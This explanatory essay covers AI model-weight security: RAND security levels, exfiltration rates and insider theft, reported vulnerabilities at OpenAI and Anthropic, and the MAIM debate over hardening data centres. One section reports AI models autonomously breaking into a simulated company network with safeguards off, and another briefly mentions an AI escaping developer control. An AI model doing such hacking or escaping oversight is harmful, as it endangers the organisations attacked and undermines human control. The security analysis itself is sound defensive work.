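The calculation also counts spies rather than thefts, and a spy still has to get the weights out. With a copy-resistant interface, the company could limit real access to 50 people while the other 1,950 kept working. RAND thought such interfaces could greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

### How long two terabytes take to leave

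A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 4.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. If the hardware allowed only 100 gigabytes a day to leave the building, the same copy would take 20 days.

Some of the experts thought limits like this one would be an extremely useful defence and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. The small size of text gives the first group some support. English takes about six bytes a word, so a limit of 100 gigabytes a day would still let out about 16 billion words of answers. But a company that serves images and video, or whose researchers regularly move whole models between sites, would reach the limit much sooner.

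The 4.4 hours could easily be an overestimate, because data centres often have connections a hundred times as fast, which would transfer the model out in under three minutes. A thief could also cut the 20 days to five by first compressing each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality. Several thieves using different exits would be faster still if the limit applied to each exit separately.

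Limiting how fast data can leave also works only if staff watch what is leaving and can shut the connection. Edward Snowden copied files for nearly eleven months before the NSA knew. At 100 gigabytes a day, that would be long enough to copy this model more than fifteen times.

The biggest omission is theft on a portable drive. A fast one can write about a gigabyte a second, so an insider who could plug it into the right machine would have the whole model in a little over half an hour, and the network limit would not apply. The company would then depend on physical measures, such as blocked ports, a colleague who has to be present, a ban on personal devices and a search at the door.

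Encryption creates one more exception. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, which might be 32 bytes long, too small for any practical limit on data transfer to stop. The key could also escape through a side channel such as stray emissions. Many experts thought these emissions were far too slow to carry a whole model, and shielding a room is worthwhile mainly because they could carry a key or a password.

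### Methods that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, have the same advantage for a thief. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scheme to cover them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A company that stole a year's worth of these improvements could get almost three times as much out of the same chips.

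The study lists 44 ways to steal insights and five levels of protection against them, ISL1 to ISL5, to be used in addition to suitable protection for the weights. A company may reasonably choose different levels for the two. For example, it might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

The participating experts rated theft through people, and through weaknesses in a company's own procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Many of these losses would involve no spy, only an engineer who explains too much at a conference or talks about work at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their central principle and apply it more strictly at each level from ISL2 upwards.

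The first two levels are mostly good practice, which many leading companies may already follow. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats, and divisions within the company's network. ISL4 and ISL5 would change working life a great deal, with measures that include isolated, compartmented facilities shielded against stray emissions, background checks to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need government help with some of these measures.

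The scientists at Los Alamos accepted limits on travel and outside contact in exchange for talking freely inside the fence. The highest security levels for insights restrict both outside contact and internal discussion. That would probably slow research, as many Manhattan Project scientists complained that compartmentalisation did. Nevo's reassurance about SCIFs also fits weights much better than insights, because weights can be kept in one room, whereas protecting insights at the highest levels could mean putting a large share of the researchers behind shielded walls.

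Even then, the walls would keep a microphone in the next building from picking up conversations and a visitor from seeing a whiteboard, but they wouldn't keep a researcher from taking what they know to a rival.

### Where the companies stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters said it could not independently verify the report. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) also says "at or just below", while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns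 Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. These accounts all rely on the same newspaper story, so they do not confirm one another.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, supported the lower reading. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who helped reform the NSA after Snowden and later became a deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should make them do it. Neuberger is not an entirely independent source, because RAND thanked her among the experts who contributed to its 2024 study.

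Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The complaint is fair, because many SL3 measures, such as monitoring access to the weights, would be hard to judge from outside, and a reviewer could miss defences that the company keeps secret for good reason.

Anthropic had already said much the same, however, about the larger question of whether it could keep out a state. According to Faisal, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it. The exact rating is in dispute, but this admission is stronger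 evidence than the anonymous sources because a company has little reason to understate its own security in public.

Most of the coverage was about foreign hackers, but RAND also expects a company that reaches SL3 to be able to stop a disgruntled employee. A company just short of SL3 may be unable to stop an ordinary insider, let alone one backed by a foreign intelligence service. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes identifies the measures that the companies lack, so some of them could be physical. SL3's physical requirements are modest, though, and a company could meet them with constant guards or locks, regular searches of the premises, and hired testers who try to get in.

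Both companies have started work on staffing. SL4 calls for a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies. In November, Constantin reported the hiring of former intelligence officers, who would bring that experience. These officers can start work long before anyone has designed a new building.

### An AI breaks into a simulated company

RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that skilled hacking is scarce and that only states have much of it. AI is making that assumption doubtful. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced AI. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, gave it stronger defences than its earlier ones, and did not deliberately leave a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help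 in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the much harder simulation in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

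The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. A real company's staff might have noticed something within five hours, although in several of the thefts described earlier the victims took months. Neither model had to reach a fully isolated system like the one SL5 requires for weights. The test is mainly evidence about ordinary company networks, and it suggests that many more people could soon be able to carry out attacks that once needed a skilled team.

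Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. For a company guarding weights, the obvious response is to keep them off any network an intruder can reach. Defenders can also use the same models to search for flaws in their own systems, as security teams are already expected to do under SL4 and SL5.

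Easier hacking should make physical security more important in the long run, even though fences do not stop hacking, because isolating the model weights forces attackers back to methods that need access to the site. An AI system can help plan such an operation but cannot physically enter the site.

On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt data. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to move to newer forms of encryption as soon as possible. RAND's scheme depends on encryption at every level, to protect weights in transit and to make a stolen copy useless. If some of that encryption fails before companies replace it, they will depend more on controlling who can touch the machines and cables.

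### The building that weights would need

Protecting weights against theft by a state does require physical security. RAND's measures come down to controlling a limited space, together with everyone and everything that enters or leaves it:

- guards at all times, and a record of everyone who enters
- a second person to supervise anybody near the weights
- a ban on personal devices, and inspection of the equipment that remains
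- regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices
- shielding and other protection against eavesdropping and stray emissions

RAND's lists for the five security levels do not include underground construction, blast protection, reinforced roofs or defences against missiles, partly because the study left out sabotage. The researchers did consider theft by force, including armed break-ins and military takeovers, but their physical measures against it were still guards, locks and surveillance.

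Heavy construction could help a little against theft. It makes eavesdropping harder, but metal shielding in an ordinary building can do the same. Thick walls would also delay an armed group. During the delay, a company that had kept no spare encryption keys could destroy the ones it had, leaving the thieves with files they could not read. But destroying a key takes seconds, so a solid door and a well-rehearsed procedure should be enough without fifty metres of rock.

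A data centre's location may matter more than the thickness of its walls. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that is trying to steal the weights secretly. But a government acting on its own territory can send soldiers, as Myanmar's army did in 2021 when it broke into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted. A company that keeps its weights in a country whose government might want them cannot solve that problem by hiring more private guards.

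These protections are hard to apply at the scale of a data centre. A SCIF may be a single room with a few dozen regular users, but a leading model runs on thousands of chips, and the data centre that houses them needs frequent deliveries, repairs and visits from contractors. SL5 would require someone to supervise every visitor near the weights and inspect what they brought. RAND warned that some SL5 measures could take years to put in place, and that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security agencies.

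## Is theft prevention a pretext for hardening AI sites? The argument of 2024–2026

RAND's measures against theft include guards, locks and shielded rooms but no bunkers, so anyone who wants to put an AI data centre underground needs another reason, most obviously to survive an attack. But some strategists think AI sites should stay vulnerable to attack, and a government that disagreed might find it easier to cite the risk of theft as a pretext for hardening them.

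### Motive, effect and perception

The word "pretext" can cover three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The pretext claim is that planners cite theft when they really want a site to survive an attack. Proving it would take internal documents, or testimony from people involved, showing that the planners' private reasons differed from their public ones. Spending could provide weaker evidence. If a company justified a project entirely by the risk of theft but spent most of the money on deep tunnels and anti-aircraft missiles, that risk would not explain what it had built.

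One claim is that protection against theft also makes a site harder to attack, whatever the planners intended. Engineers can test this without knowing anybody's motives, for example by hiring a team to try to disable a site before and after the new measures are added.

Testing the claim that rivals will suspect a pretext even if there is none would require evidence from the rivals themselves, such as their intelligence assessments, diplomatic protests or changes of plan.

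### Why MAIM needs vulnerable sites

The case against hardening comes from the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) modelled on nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone controlled it might dominate all others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would fear for their survival in either case, so they would disable the project before it was finished. If every state expected this, none would gain by trying for a monopoly.

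Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions that a rival could take:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the developer's internal messages and get into its employees' devices and its buildings, partly to learn what to target.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints. The theft of weights is also on this rung.
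3. **Overt cyberattack.** Hackers delete code or shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply, and the developer can see that someone has attacked it.
4. **Physical attack.** The rival strikes the data centre, or the power plant that supplies it, with missiles or other weapons.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The rival attacks many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because the quieter methods would work. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault.

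A state determined to win a monopoly might try to escape this threat by burying its data centres, since nobody can currently defend those above ground against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate, without showing how, that burial could make construction take three to five times as long. A data centre that takes 18 months to build above ground would then take four and a half to seven and a half years. They also expect burial to bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars, cause serious cooling problems, and make it very difficult to add chips later.

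Even a buried project would be exposed to insiders and hackers, and to sabotage during its long construction. A rival could also threaten something else the state valued. If this is right, burial would be a very expensive way to remove only the upper part of the escalation ladder.

Hendrycks and colleagues still want "formal understandings" that states will not fortify their data centres. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. A country that could shoot down a retaliatory strike might feel safe enough to attack first, so each side agreed to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rumours of hardening could cause alarm even if nobody was attempting it.

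This claim about perception rests on an analogy, not on evidence of what officials in Beijing or Washington believe about data centres. The treaty does show that two hostile states once took a defensive measure seriously enough to restrict it by law. The United States' withdrawal in 2002 shows that such agreements can end.

### How much theft protection the theory allows

Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their weights, but only well enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would leak a model for ideological reasons. They recommend ordinary precautions such as two-step logins, automatic screen locks and closing the blinds during internal presentations. They also want companies to give access to the weights only to people who need it and to run programmes to detect insider threats, with governments helping to vet staff. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more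 about public release than about theft by a superpower, because terrorists could then download and use a dangerous model.

"Superintelligence Strategy" advises against trying to prevent theft by a superpower. The effort could take years of extreme measures, and more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Many others would struggle to get a clearance. A company that removed all these people would lose much of its talent to other countries and then have to move the remaining staff to an isolated site. The paper concludes that such measures would be ineffective and self-destructive, and would "heighten MAIM escalation risks" (MAIM stands for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction).

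The last of these objections matters most here. The authors oppose the strictest protection against theft partly because it could destabilise relations between rivals, even if the planners are truthful about its purpose.

### Replies from the critics

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that vulnerability would keep the peace. They argue that nuclear deterrence works because a launch is unmistakable, the victim knows who is responsible, and retaliation is very likely to succeed. AI development has no equivalent of a launch because projects advance in small steps. A rival would struggle to say which step justified an attack, and might not even see it.

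An attack might also fail, because the developer could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. The attacker would be taking a huge risk, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States threatens massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and makes it hard for rivals to judge their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. They openly discuss hardening as a defence against sabotage.

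They also point out that theft might prevent the monopoly that MAIM is meant to prevent, because a state that can steal its rival's model need not fall far behind. A commenter defending MAIM beneath their article suggested that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. The commenter also listed hardened buildings and projects that are harder to spy on or steal from as developments that could erode mutual vulnerability. On this view, good protection against theft is destabilising even if it isn't a pretext for hardening sites.

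The political scientist Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals can count chips and data centres but may not be able to see a better algorithm from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that surprised senior American policymakers, even though the US government had been watching China's AI industry for years. A sudden breakthrough could leave a rival no time to react.

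Arnold argues that spying to monitor a rival's progress differs only slightly from spying to steal its secrets. Counterintelligence that prevents theft therefore also prevents monitoring. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing may miss a dangerous project, attack a harmless one, or strike first because it fears the other side is about to.

None of these writers accuses anyone of exaggerating theft to justify hardening, so the claim about motive is a hypothesis. One way to test it is to look at what the advocates of secure sites asked for.

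### "Lock Down the Labs"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known call for military-grade protection in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Harris and Harris (2025) note in *America's Superintelligence Project* that he had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security before the company fired him, allegedly for leaking. His concern about theft therefore predated his public argument.

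Aschenbrenner wanted:

- fully air-gapped data centres, protected like the most secure military bases, with "physical fortifications", cleared staff and an armed-response capability on site
- all researchers working in SCIFs
- intense vetting, constant monitoring of staff and strict compartmentalisation
- approval from more than one person before anyone could run code
- close scrutiny of hardware suppliers, and regular attempts by the NSA or a similar body to break in

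He justified nearly all of this as protection against theft. He worried most that China would steal a model that can do AI research by itself and use it to catch up almost immediately. He added that good security would keep models away from terrorists, and that an air gap could help contain an AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

Only the fortifications and the response team on Aschenbrenner's list would do much against a physical attack, and they would mainly stop intruders on the ground. He did not say what he meant by fortifications, but he thought foreign special forces might try to raid an AI site, so walls and armed guards could plausibly have been meant to prevent theft. The list contains no burial, air defence or blast protection, which he would have needed to include if he was using theft as a pretext for making data centres bombproof.

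### Gladstone's case for protecting against both

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, published their report in April 2025. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and worked with former special forces soldiers to inspect a large AI data centre. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they gave sabotage as much attention as theft.

One of the former soldiers described an attack costing less than $20,000 that would destroy a vital component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The authors valued the site at about $2 billion and estimated that preventing the attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, or 0.015% of the site's value if the figure is $300,000. The published version redacts the method, so outsiders cannot check it. But a company wouldn't need espionage as a pretext for spending so little to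 prevent the attack.

*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also describes two real incidents that the authors told Perrigo they had learned of. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on a single component would have shut down a similar site for months if it had succeeded. The authors named neither company, so these incidents are weak evidence. OpenAI told Perrigo that the report's claims about OpenAI's security appeared outdated.

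Harris and Harris come closer than anyone else discussed here to using theft as a reason for hardening. They argue as follows:

1. A company builds a data centre so secure that nobody can steal the model from it.
2. A rival destroys or disables the building.
3. The company must stop work or move to a less secure site.
4. If it is in a race, it cannot afford to stop, so it moves.
5. The rival steals the model from the less secure site.

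They conclude that a company in a race to superintelligence cannot protect its weights from theft without also protecting its data centre from destruction. They credit Hendrycks with an important exception. If states are only trying to stop each other from reaching superintelligence, a company that loses its data centre can store a copy of the weights securely and wait.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't require a bunker. A second secure site, ready for use, would also prevent the move to a less secure one. That would be expensive, because the authors doubt that existing data centres can be upgraded to the necessary standard. The rival would also have to attack a major American facility, and risk war, merely to create an opportunity for theft.

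Harris and Harris make this argument openly. They explain the link between theft and sabotage, and reject the idea of an impenetrable fortress. They want enough protection to force an attacker to mount an operation that investigators can trace, so that the United States can threaten to retaliate. They also want American agencies to actively delay China's progress and help the United States keep a substantial lead. China would have good reason to be alarmed by these stated aims, whatever it thought about the fortifications.

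It is hard to infer the motive behind a plan to build a data centre in a remote place, because remote sites have been recommended for different reasons. Harris and Harris recommend them because they would be harder for spies to watch and infiltrate, and because an attack would harm fewer bystanders. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend them only so that a strike on a data centre would not hit a city.

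### Eight measures compared

The table gives rough judgements of how much each measure helps against theft, covert sabotage and attack from the air.

| Measure | Theft | Covert sabotage | Bombs, drones and missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | Stop intruders; may find drives | Stop intruders; little use against staff | No help |
| Shielded rooms | Block eavesdropping | Little help | Little help |
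| Air gaps | Help a great deal | Help a great deal | No help |
| Vetting | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat | No help |
| Fewer copies of the weights | Help a great deal | Make recovery harder | Make recovery harder |
| Burial | Little help | Little help | Helps a great deal |
| Air defence | No help | No help | Helps against drones; much less against the fastest missiles |
| Dispersed backups | Make theft easier | Make recovery easier | Save the model but not the computers |

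Burial adds little protection against theft because the staff and cables that thieves can exploit have to go underground too. Edward Snowden, for example, took his documents from a tunnel. A buried site has few entrances to guard, but a well-designed building above ground can have few as well. Air defence is useless against theft because thieves have no reason to arrive by air. A company that buried its site or installed air defences and cited only theft as the reason would deserve suspicion.

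Keeping more copies of the weights makes total loss less likely but theft more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that each copy has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year and a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. If a company keeps three copies instead of one, the chance that a thief gets at least one roughly triples to 6 per cent (1 − 0.98³), while the chance that all are destroyed falls by a factor of 25 to 0.8 per cent (0.2³).

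Encryption eases this trade-off if the company stores the keys separately from the backups. But to restore a backup quickly in an emergency, somebody must be able to get to the keys quickly.

Advice on how many copies of the weights to keep is also evidence of motive, because having fewer copies makes theft harder but makes it easier for an attack to destroy them all. RAND's advice to keep the copies in a few monitored systems fits its stated concern with theft, and would be strange if it were secretly preparing for missile attacks.

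### When theft protection leaves only violent options

The claim about effect is strongest for measures other than physical fortification, because thieves and saboteurs can often use the same access. An insider who can copy a model's weights may also be able to alter them, and a hacker who can read data in a training system may also be able to slow the system down. Vetting, air gaps and supervision therefore prevent much of both theft and sabotage.

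Suppose a company reached RAND's highest security level in an ordinary building above ground. This would block most of the espionage and covert sabotage on MAIM's ladder. It would also make overt cyberattacks harder, although a power station outside the fence might still be exposed. The building would be no better protected against missiles or bombs, but a rival would have lost most of its options short of violence.

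The rival's next move is hard to predict. It might give up, since a missile strike on American soil could start a war. Or it might launch the strike because it had no smaller step available, perhaps after misjudging a project it could no longer observe. Hendrycks and colleagues hope physical attacks will be unnecessary, but that depends on quieter methods continuing to work.

They try to avoid the problem by recommending protection against terrorists and ideological insiders but not against superpowers. The two are difficult to separate. Access limits that stop an employee from leaking a model for ideological reasons also hinder one who works for China. Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states often train or support non-state groups, so stopping those groups requires many of the measures designed to stop states. AI models that can break into well-defended networks make the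 separation even harder, because stopping a criminal who has such a model may soon require the same defences as stopping a foreign intelligence service.

Strict theft protection would reduce covert sabotage, but a rival would probably keep some covert options. Stuxnet reached Iranian computers that had no connection to the internet. According to Harris and Harris, the great majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. Strict protection would therefore probably leave the advantage with the states that make the equipment.

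Weak protection could also lead to violence. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China could watch an American company approach superintelligence, steal what it needs, sabotage the company and finish the work itself. A state that already has a copy of the model loses less by destroying the original project, so preventing theft would remove a reason to attack.

Openness might resolve some of this conflict. If inspectors could confirm that a site was not building a dangerous system, a rival would have less need to spy on it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine the code on site and report only whether the developer was keeping its commitments, without revealing its secrets. They admit the idea is speculative. Harris and Harris found no national security professional who took cooperation with China seriously, and they expect tamper-proof ways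 of checking compliance to take years. For now, companies have no reliable way to reassure a rival they have locked out.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Since March 2026, planners have had a reason they can state openly for hardening data centres. A few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) dates the strikes to 1 March and calls them the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Iranian state media linked the attack to suspicions that the sites supported American military and intelligence work.

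Iran made further threats in April, including one to destroy Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and others. In July its Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. When TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared, neither Amazon nor any American or Bahraini official had confirmed the claim. Amazon's services in Bahrain had already been offline for months.

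The confirmed attacks did lasting damage. In September AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers of the UAE sites had recovered by using backups or copying data to other regions, but data stored only in the lost facilities was gone.

The location of the copies mattered. Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres meant to keep working if another group fails. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Haranas (2026) reports damage to several zones in Bahrain. A war can hit every zone in a small country, so the risks to copies there are not independent, contrary to the assumption in the calculation above. A copy on another continent is much better protection, but it also gives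 thieves another place to look.

These strikes were part of an ordinary war, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so they are poor evidence for MAIM's prediction that states will attack each other's AI projects. They show that a state at war is willing to bomb commercial data centres, and that cheap drones can permanently disable them. The owner of a data centre in the Gulf can now ask for a stronger roof or air defence just by pointing to Bahrain. By September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

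In the United States, the publicly stated reasons for hardening AI sites are less dramatic. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have attacked generators and other exposed equipment with homemade explosives, and it expects more physical attacks on American sites from Americans than from foreign states. It also cites a survey in which 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024. Better fences and enclosed generators would help against such attackers, but bunkers would be excessive.

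Such modest hardening need not upset the balance that Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve. A roof that stops a small drone would not stop a hypersonic missile, so a superpower could still destroy the site.

A government needs a pretext only when its real reason would cause trouble, and protecting a building from drones now causes very little. That could change if states accepted the understandings that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A government that had promised not to harden its data centres against attack would have a strong incentive to describe thick walls as protection against spies. Negotiators could limit this by restricting burial and air defence, which satellites can often detect and which do little to prevent theft. Guards, vetting and air gaps would remain unrestricted, but they would still block most of a rival's covert options.
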